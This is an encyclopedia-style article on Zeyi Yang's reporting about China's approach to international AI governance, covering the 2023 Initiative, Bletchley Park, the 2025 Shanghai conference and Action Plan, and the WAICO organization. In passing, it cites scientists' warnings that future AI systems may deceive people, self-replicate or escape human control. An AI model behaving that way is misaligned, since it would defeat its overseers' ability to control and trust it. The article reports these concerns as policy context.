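# Zeyi Yang's reporting on China's stance toward global AI governance and safety summits

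## Yang's beat and China's first global AI proposals, 2023 to 2024

Zeyi Yang is a journalist who has spent most of his career explaining Chinese technology to readers outside China, chiefly at MIT Technology Review and then at WIRED. Some of his work covers what the Chinese government wants from international rules on artificial intelligence, and how far it shares the fears about dangerous AI that have brought other governments together. China gave its first full answer in October 2023 with a statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the 2023 Initiative"). Two weeks later it sent a vice-minister to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In July 2025 it released a longer program, the Global AI Governance Action Plan ("the 2025 Action Plan"), which Yang discussed in his WIRED newsletter.

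AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. AI safety is the narrower work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and the loss of human control over them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 it meant models like GPT-4, which newer ones have since overtaken. A government can do a lot of AI governance but little about the safety of frontier AI, and much of the argument about China depends on this distinction.

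Yang grew up in Wuhan, studied philosophy at Peking University and took a master's degree in journalism and international affairs at Columbia. According to Talking Biz News, a trade site, he became a reporting fellow at Rest of World in June 2020 and then joined Protocol to cover China. His MIT Technology Review staff biography, *Zeyi Yang*, lists semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media among his subjects there. He also wrote the magazine's China Report newsletter and co-wrote the Made in China newsletter at WIRED with Louise Matsakis. In August 2026 the New York Times announced that it had hired him to cover Chinese science, starting September 28. Roush (2026) reported the hire in *Wang departs Wired for NY Times in China*, which misnames Yang in the headline but includes a memo from the Times's science editor, Bill Wasik, with the correct name.

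### Rules at home

Yang's MIT Technology Review pieces that help most in understanding Beijing's diplomacy are about the rules it was writing for its own companies. On January 5, 2024, he and two colleagues, Tate Ryan-Mosley and Melissa Heikkilä, published an outlook on AI policy for the coming year. (Ryan-Mosley credits Yang and Heikkilä in Government Technology's *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI* (2024).) In the version republished as Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024), they argued that lawmakers had settled on a vision in 2023 and would start acting on it in 2024. They described an American approach that was friendly to industry and left each agency to write its own rules, and a European one built on a single sweeping law, the AI Act. They counted China among the governments that had already acted, with specific rules for technologies such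 as recommender algorithms, which pick what a user sees next.

Yang's "Four things to know about China's new AI rules in 2024" covered four points, which the futurist Mark van Rijmenam listed in a summary, *Navigating the AI Maze*: a comprehensive AI law being drafted, a "negative list" of areas that AI companies should avoid, third-party evaluation of models, and a lenient line on copyright. The first three add controls, while the fourth gives the industry room to grow but disadvantages the people who own the training material. China's legislature put AI legislation into its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, it has published no official draft, and academics wrote the detailed texts in circulation.

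"Safety" in these domestic rules covers much that a Western safety researcher would not consider safety. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 issued a draft on how to judge whether a generative AI model is acceptable. MIT Technology Review explained the draft that month, but the AIPressRoom copy, *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI*, has no byline, so it is safer to credit the magazine than Yang. A company would have to check 4,000 random pieces of data from each training source and blacklist any source in which more than 5 percent was "illegal and negative information". *AI Safety in China #4*, from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, describes further requirements. Reviewers would check 4,000 items of the training data by hand, at least 96 percent of which would have to pass, and put 1,000 test questions to the finished model,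 with a pass rate of at least 90 percent. An appendix listed 31 hazards in five categories, one of which was content that violates "socialist core values".

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the magazine that the draft was an adaptation of China's existing censorship system. He also called it the most grounded and specific document he had seen on the subject. Both descriptions are accurate. The draft was about what a chatbot may say, and contained almost nothing on whether a very capable model might help someone build a weapon or escape its operators' control. But it specified sample sizes and pass marks. Concordia AI noted that officials could later apply the same methods to frontier risks.

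Yang interviewed Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, about why Beijing regulates in this stop-and-go way. Zhang describes a cycle in Chinese technology policy in which officials begin with lax rules and let companies expand, then crack down hard, then loosen again. In her academic work, Zhang (2024) placed AI in a lenient phase and warned that regulation could lag so far behind the technology that accidents, or even disasters, follow. She concluded that other countries urgently needed to talk to China about safety. Her argument for dialogue is unusual because it rests on the weakness of China's domestic controls rather than on China's power.

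The Chinese government in these pieces is an active regulator that wants a large AI industry, polices speech closely, and eases its rules when they start to hurt growth. Someone who knows those rules in detail will find it hard to believe the popular views that China regulates nothing because it is racing, or that it controls everything. This is useful context for the same government's statements about the future of humanity. Yang has not said how this reporting shaped his own view of Beijing, so any link is an inference.

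### The 2023 Initiative

Searches found no article by Yang on the 2023 Initiative or the Bletchley summit, so this account of both relies on official texts and other reporters. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on October 18, 2023, at the opening ceremony of the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. Much of the audience came from developing countries, which are also a major focus of the Initiative.

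The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The most political of them concerns access. China proposes that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights" to develop and use AI, and that countries should share knowledge and make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

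The text names no country, but its target was clear. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, recounts that the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 17, the day before Xi spoke. Within hours of the text's release, the state-run Global Times contrasted China's openness with an American "blockade" in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The new chip rules can hardly have prompted an eleven-point diplomatic text overnight, but the original controls were already a year old, and the access clause seems to respond to them.

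The 2023 Initiative covers more safety issues than its critics might expect, but in less detail than a safety researcher would like. In it, China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control at all times, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It urges countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organized criminals, and to be prudent with military AI, "especially major countries". Concordia AI took the line on terrorism as a hint that China might join in sharing information about such misuse. The Initiative sets no threshold above which a model needs testing and gives no body the job of checking compliance.

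Some Chinese scientists went much further at about the same time. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, convened a meeting at Ditchley Park in England with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The participants declared that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration and outside safety audits of models above a set level of capability, and to agree on red lines that would require a system to be shut down if it crossed them. They also wanted at least a third of AI research money to go to safety and governance. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had registration and security reviews for algorithms, though these were not designed for frontier safety. Such measures would therefore have required less new work from Beijing's bureaucracy than from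 most, which makes their absence from the official text more significant.

Other clauses protect governments from each other. Suppliers of AI products must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in another country's "social systems". Decisions should be made gradually, by consensus, and with full respect for differences in national policy. These clauses are valuable to China because they would let it take part in global AI governance without putting its own censorship, such as TC260's list of forbidden content, up for discussion. The proposals on privacy, discrimination and ethics review, by contrast, contain little that a European official would object to.

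In the last proposal, China calls for developing countries to have a larger voice and more help, and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern AI. It does not propose a body itself, and Concordia AI found it unclear what sort of institution China had in mind. In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Concordia AI judged the document the most comprehensive that China had yet issued on international AI governance. The deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), was still calling it the blueprint in July 2025, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.

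### Bletchley Park

The timing meant China had a position ready for the British summit. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, wrote in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that an announcement two weeks ahead helped Beijing set the tone. The summit was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's project, and its agenda was much narrower than Xi's. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented the summit as the start of a global process to identify, evaluate and mitigate the risks of frontier AI.

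China's invitation was controversial in Britain. Allegations of Chinese spying in Westminster were in the news, and Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, criticized the decision to invite China. Sunak replied in a speech on October 26 that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) acknowledged that the invitation might look contradictory, given how close British policy was to Washington's, but gave three reasons for it: China was among the leaders in AI capability, it had already written detailed regulations, and Britain probably wanted it in a planned international research body. Sunak conceded afterwards that it "wasn't an easy decision". According to UKTN (2023), he also said he could not be certain China would keep to what it had agreed.

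Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary on November 1, sharing the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The meeting was about frontier risk, but Wu's speech also covered access to AI. He said China was willing to talk with all sides about AI safety and to contribute to an international framework. Much of the rest came almost word for word from the 2023 Initiative. In the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters, Wu said that large and small countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for AI technologies to be public "on open source terms". The passages in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), on a people-centered approach and on using AI itself to prevent risks, also have counterparts in the Initiative. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation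 at summit* stressed the plea for developing countries.

Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw two points of friction in the speech. He took the claim that every nation has a right to AI as an allusion to the chip controls. The speech also defended open release just as some people in the West were growing uneasy about it, since anyone can misuse a powerful model once it is released. Drexel added that China benefits from open release. Because Beijing's stated principle matched its interest, it is hard to tell from the speech alone how much weight it gave each.

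China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI carries serious risks. They agreed to identify the risks they share, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop policies across countries to reduce them. In the chair's summary, the UK government called this "an initial mutual understanding", which is a fair description because no signatory took on a duty to test, limit or disclose anything. Still, the United States and China had signed the same text, a result that skeptics had told Sunak was impossible.

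Accounts conflict over whether China took part in the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters on November 2 that the day's talks did not include China's representatives, and an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald said China did not attend. A day later, according to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended Thursday's ministerial meeting, although he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* reports that when Reuters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry referred the question to the British hosts, who declined to explain.

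The reporters were probably describing different sessions. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts that day while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a parallel session with her foreign counterparts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, wrote in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the British had invited China only to the ministerial meeting. So Wu probably attended Donelan's session rather than Sunak's. Only his own ministry's account places him at the summit that day, but Donelan's session was an obvious one for him to attend.

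Sunak led the sessions that mattered for testing. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN for the first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. China was not on the list. Leading AI companies were due to attend the second session. That day, "like-minded governments" and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Asked why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak said that it had been right to include China in some parts of the summit, and that Britain had got what it wanted because China had attended, engaged and signed up to the communiqué. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said more bluntly the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions.

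The Bletchley summit included China in the general statement but not in the practical work, two weeks after Beijing had complained of exclusive groups. There was a case for leaving China out of that work. The leading companies taking part, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were American or British-based, and a government that was helping to restrict China's access to advanced technology would have found it hard to invite Chinese officials to discuss unreleased models. Still, later criticism that Beijing prefers principles to mechanisms should take this exclusion into account.

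Experts who spoke to Henshall disagreed about what this meant for relations between the two powers. Drexel thought it was a mistake to see them as coming together. He said American diplomats complain that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems to its rivalry with the United States, and that joining the safety discussion might simply give Beijing time to develop its own AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow both backed despite terrible relations. The two experts disagree mainly about whether AI safety can be kept separate from the rest of the relationship, as nuclear proliferation partly was. Bletchley was a poor test of this because it required so little of either side. The organizers of the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, kept to the British invitation list and again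 invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

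## The July 2025 newsletter on the Shanghai conference

WIRED published "Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World" on July 31, 2025, as an edition of Yang and Matsakis's newsletter, Made in China. It is written in the first person, but it is unclear from the text whether "I" is Yang or Matsakis, so crediting the opinions to the newsletter is safer than crediting them to Yang alone. Much of its description of the conference comes from WIRED's Will Knight, who was in Shanghai and told the writer about it.

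The event was the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's largest annual AI gathering, which ran from July 26 to 28. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), earlier conferences were almost exclusively domestic, but this one drew many more foreigners. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI may escape human control. Most of the conference was a trade fair. Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025) recounts overheard arguments about which models are easiest to build apps on and whether humanoid robots are tools or companions. But it also describes a "chasm" between Beijing's strategy and the White House's.

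### The newsletter's argument

The newsletter opens with the timing of the American and Chinese plans. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, which Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes as a policy for keeping American supremacy in a race with China. China's 2025 Action Plan came out three days later, and Yang doubted that this was a coincidence. But the conference determined the Chinese release date, and a thirteen-point diplomatic text takes longer than three days to draft and clear. If Chinese officials wanted a contrast with Washington, they probably planned it before they had read the American document.

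The newsletter next describes the opening speech by Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, as a sober case for global cooperation, far from the America-first mood in Washington. The government did not publish the full speech, but the official summary, which Geopolitechs (2025) translated, lists three suggestions: spread the benefits of existing AI more widely, cooperate on research, and strengthen joint governance. Li also said that humans should control AI however it develops. Concordia AI, which had staff in the hall, wrote in its *Special Edition* (2025) that the main messages were very similar to those of Li's speech a year earlier, with few updates on safety.

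The newsletter cites several people to argue that Chinese experts take safety seriously. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed institute, presented his team's safety work and suggested that the government could help monitor commercial models for vulnerabilities. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences hoped that safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China, Singapore and elsewhere would work together. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said a visitor could have spent the whole week at safety events, and argued that American and Chinese models pose much the same risks because developers build them in similar ways.

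The fourth was Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who had attended a closed meeting on safety policy. He expected China, Singapore, Britain and the EU to lead work on guardrails for frontier AI now that the US had stepped back. He noted that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major US lab that had sent staff to the forum. The other labs may have stayed away for reasons besides indifference to safety. In March, the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main AI research institutes, on a trade blacklist, and AI Frontiers predicted that this would discourage even exchanges that remained legal.

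Zhou's evidence is the most solid of the four. That week his laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception by models. A companion report tested 18 leading models against the framework. The laboratory used test software from Britain's institute, and AI Frontiers called the work a significant step forward but still far behind American and British efforts.

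Tse's remark about the number of events is weaker evidence of a change, because Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the conference, compared with 15 in 2024. The foreign audience had grown, however, which may explain why so many Western visitors were surprised. Safety was also more prominent than before, as one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about it for the first time.

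The newsletter's central claim is that China and the United States appear to have "switched positions". Observers had once expected censorship to hold back Chinese AI companies. Now the White House wanted American models to pursue "objective truth", which the newsletter treats as an ideological demand. China, meanwhile, was asking the United Nations to help lead and governments to regulate. The newsletter also cites the Trump administration's failed attempt to bar American states from passing AI laws for ten years, and Xi Jinping's growing interest in guardrails. It concludes that Beijing increasingly looks like "the adult in the room" beside an erratic Washington.

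The writer called China's campaign a charm offensive and presented the American retreat as a rare opening for Beijing, but left open how well the campaign would work. The writer was also unsure whether Chinese companies would embrace safety as warmly as officials and academics had.

### What the 2025 Action Plan proposes

Most of the plan is about building AI and spreading its use. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for faster construction of clean power, data centers and computing capacity, and for more AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farms. It also calls for public services to lead in adopting AI, and covers high-quality training data and standards for AI's energy and water use.

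Access for poorer countries is a theme throughout the plan. It calls on the leading AI countries to help with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training programs and shared datasets. It also supports cross-border open-source communities and fewer technology barriers, but it promises a free flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. The plan backs the existing international standards bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, and calls for industry to help speed up work on standards.

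The newsletter is right about the United Nations. The plan calls it "the main channel" and backs two new UN mechanisms, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It calls just as firmly for respect for national sovereignty and differences in development. Just Security, a law and policy forum, noted that the plan avoids naming the United States or any other country and its overall tone does not favor deregulation.

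Only the tenth of the thirteen points is devoted to safety. It is the longest, but still makes up only about a tenth of the text. In it, the drafters call for:

- risk assessments, with different rules for different levels of risk;
- a system for testing and evaluating AI;
- shared information about threats, and plans for emergencies;
- better data security;
- more research to make AI interpretable, transparent and safe;
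- ways to trace AI services in order to prevent misuse.

The plan also addresses safety through guidelines for open-source projects, regular checks on public-sector systems, and platforms through which countries could recognize each other's safety assessments. Mutual recognition is among the most useful ideas in the document because developers could then avoid repeating the same tests in every market. Concordia AI read the plan as a strong signal of support for international safety measures.

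But the plan never mentions catastrophic risk, weapons or terrorism. The 2023 Initiative had at least named terrorists and military AI. The Shanghai Consensus, a statement from a meeting of scientists in the city that same week, was much more specific. Signed by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others, it warns that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. According to Geopolitechs' summary, it calls on developers to test models internally and through outside experts before release, and to tell governments if a model could, for example, help an amateur make biological or chemical weapons. It also calls for red lines that countries could verify, which the official plan does not include.

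The plan binds no one, including China. Its verbs are "call for", "encourage" and "need to", and it has no deadlines or budget. The conference issued it, rather than the central government directly, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out. The US AI Action Plan is not self-executing either, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, but its recommendations go to named federal agencies that work for the president. The American plan is largely a list of tasks for its own government, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to other countries. Comparing them, as the newsletter does, makes China look more cooperative than a comparison of the two countries' domestic policies would.

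The newsletter also leaves out the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in the same speech, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated goals were to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the AI divide between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance better. The plan does not mention it either, and details were scarce, although Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it. The newsletter's omission is significant because readers would gather that China wanted to work through the United Nations without learning that it also wanted a new organization based in China. China launched WAICO at the 2026 conference, as described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

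### Did the two countries switch positions?

The part of the claim about the United States is well supported. In November 2023, the United States and Britain announced the first government institutes for AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit. Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. In Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of the core functions.

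The US AI Action Plan applied this attitude to diplomacy. The official page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* includes the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and calls the administration's attitude toward such bodies dubious and often inconsistent. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found that the plan treats partners mostly as potential customers or as obstacles.

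China's position had barely changed. China had supported UN discussions, wider access and risk-based testing since the 2023 Initiative, and ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the new plan as building on that initiative. Its offer now looked better because the United States had abandoned its own.

The claim is weakest on censorship, where China had given up nothing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published the day before the newsletter, examined the safety standards that Chinese regulators had issued in March, to take effect in November. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They also keep the 2023 draft's list of 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model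 with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and met its standards.

China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI offered no programs, only assurances that the government was protecting the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but added praise for official efforts. The sample is tiny, but it shows the rules affecting the finished products. No American company needs comparable political clearance before it releases a chatbot, even though the White House talks about objective truth.

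Regulators were also busier than before. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and that the regulator's teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content were due to take effect in September. Singer and Sheehan do see a slight easing over the previous two years. One possible reason is that a chatbot's slip about Tiananmen reaches a single user, while a post on social media can reach millions. They also think Beijing had grown more confident that it could control what the models say, which would make it more willing to approve products.

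These rules still barely cover the dangers that worried Hinton. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, has acknowledged a similar difference in testing. According to its comparison, summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

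### A safety institute that does not test models

Yi Zeng hopes that safety institutes will cooperate. China's own, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research centers, with its hub at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Zeng, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

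CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, although some of its members do. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. They concluded that government backing for it "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

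This is the best evidence against a generous reading of Beijing's motives, but it is an inference, and its authors also present facts that point the other way. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. CnAISDA's founding document goes further than the 2025 Action Plan by calling for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried, and that the association gives them a platform they lacked before. Even if Beijing set it up to gain a place in international talks, the government could still end up listening to the experts it sends.

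Singer and colleagues had called the July conference an early test of how seriously top leaders would take frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. CnAISDA ran the new safety session there, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that it had government support. The conference produced no binding rules. In their follow-up for AI Frontiers, Singer and colleagues still judged frontier safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth.

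### The companies

The newsletter's caveats answer part of this criticism. Its writer never said that China had solved the problem of AI safety, and the main doubt was about industry. Of 13 Chinese frontier developers that Concordia AI had examined for a recent report, only three gave details of safety assessments in their research publications. The other companies may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders cannot check those. Concordia AI, Tse's organization, had good reason to present Chinese safety work favorably, which makes its unflattering figure more believable.

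Chinese companies' voluntary commitments are little more reassuring. Seventeen companies signed commitments in December 2024 on matters such as safety teams and testing, and CnAISDA presented a revised version in Shanghai. Concordia AI counted five signatories in addition to the original group, but found the published examples of companies' practices too generic to reveal much. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, the best known of the original signatories, was missing from the second round. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record.

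Knight heard something similar from entrepreneurs in Shanghai. They told him they worried about false answers, bias and criminal misuse, but some admitted privately that existential risk mattered less to them than growing, making money and beating their competitors. Knight still expected many startups to change their attitude, because the government had signalled that it wanted companies to work on safety, and Triolo expected China's leading labs to publish more safety research. Those expectations are plausible, and Singer and Sheehan also thought that companies might become more hesitant to depart from the party's unspoken norms as it watched them more closely. In mid-2025, though, the strongest signal to those companies was "AI Plus", the campaign to put AI to work throughout the economy.

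## How Yang's reading has fared, August 2025 to December 2026

Searches found no later article by Yang on global AI governance at either WIRED or the New York Times, though they may have missed some. The closest match is *The everyday reality of AI in China* (2025), a set of slides he prepared for a teachers' workshop held that November by the 1990 Institute, an American educational nonprofit. The slides cover chatbots, homework apps and the market for researchers, but not diplomacy.

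Two of the slides are still relevant to the July newsletter. In one, Yang calls American AI companies "AGI driven" and Chinese ones "diffusion driven". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, while diffusion means getting AI into ordinary products. A company focused on diffusion has less reason to worry about a system escaping its makers' control, which fits what entrepreneurs in Shanghai had told Will Knight. In the other, Yang argues that American visa limits and research cuts are wasting an advantage in attracting Chinese talent, and asks whether China can benefit, given its censorship and the language barrier. The newsletter had similarly argued that Washington had created a diplomatic opening that Beijing might or might not use.

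According to the memo that Roush published, Yang will contribute only occasionally to the Times's China coverage outside science, so he may write less about AI diplomacy from now on. Readers have to check the newsletter's predictions against other people's reporting.

### Beijing's use of the opening

The newsletter left open how much influence Beijing would gain from the American retreat. A year later, Beijing was trying harder to gain it. Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time and gave the keynote on July 17, 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, and 432 foreign speakers.

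Five specialists discussed the speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called it one of Xi's most significant public statements on AI. He had made his most substantive earlier remarks in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those.

Much of what Xi offered was practical help. According to Caixin Global (2026), China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, set up AI application centers with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and extend its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries. The training offer is small, at about 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred countries. In a complaint directed at Washington, Xi again objected to the "overstretching" of national security, Ng and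 Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. China has made this argument against American chip controls since before the 2023 Initiative.

Free models probably do more for China's influence than training places do. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, because cheap American alternatives are scarce. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) likewise describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as central to Beijing's case for its own version of global governance.

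The clearest gain was WAICO, the organization Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries, including China but no Western state, signed its founding agreement on July 16, the day before Xi spoke. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, and Caixin Global adds Indonesia and Pakistan. Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies, so WAICO's members are not all autocracies.

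Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she would believe that WAICO was gaining support. She said China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not done especially well, though this offer was more attractive than most. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed two weeks later. That makes at least 34 signatories, less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Vietnam is notable because it has territorial disputes with China, but the five countries do little to broaden the range in the way Schaefer wanted.

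The newsletter was therefore right that Beijing could gain influence, at least among developing countries. Its explanation is less well supported. Schaefer thought WAICO would appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. The visiting leaders' requests fit her account. Cambodia's prime minister wanted wider access to advanced models and computing power, Thailand's wanted AI to fight online scams, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. Little of this depends on whether the United States attends safety summits. If it had stayed active on AI safety but kept its best chips and models expensive or unavailable, China would still have attracted many of the same governments.

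### How WAICO works

Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China. The foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter". Its seat is in Shanghai. The Chinese government says WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organization's aims.

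These aims reveal little about WAICO's powers. Searches did not turn up the text of the agreement, so it remains unclear how members vote, who pays, who appoints the leadership, and whether WAICO can set binding standards. Signing does not always make a country a full member, since many states must first ratify a treaty at home. For now, it is safer to think of WAICO as a forum for cooperation and technical help than as a regulator.

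WAICO is also more loosely tied to the United Nations than readers of the 2025 Action Plan might have expected, since the plan supported the UN as the main channel. WAICO is outside the UN system, and a promise to follow the purposes of the Charter does not by itself give the UN any say over the organization's budget or decisions.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and, according to Caixin Global, praised China's open models. He evidently did not want to treat WAICO as a rival, but he also described similar UN work, including a network for building AI skills that more than 20 countries have joined and a planned fund for AI development. A country can take part in all of these, but a small foreign ministry can follow only so many AI bodies, and WAICO, in Shanghai, comes with Chinese training and technology. China has not broken the promise in its 2025 plan, but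 it has built a second channel where it has the advantages of founder and host.

### The coalition Triolo expected

Paul Triolo had forecast that China, Singapore, Britain and the EU would lead work on guardrails for frontier AI while the United States stood aside. There is little sign that such a coalition formed. Concordia AI reported that China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI, but this was in spring 2025, before Triolo's forecast. Neither Britain nor the EU signed the WAICO agreement.

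Quiet technical cooperation, like the Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of British test software in 2025, may well have continued, but would be hard to see from outside. Triolo's forecast was about leadership, though, and by the summer of 2026 attention had moved to Washington and Beijing. He returned to Shanghai that July and reported on the conference with two other visitors and a researcher on Chinese AI governance. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) opens with an editors' introduction that mentions the next meeting between Trump and Xi, where AI governance might come up.

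### Washington returns

The American withdrawal that the newsletter and Triolo both treated as the background to everything else lasted less than a year in dealings with Beijing. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, read the 2025 leaders' meeting of APEC, a Pacific economic forum, as a sign that the two countries might engage on AI. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026.

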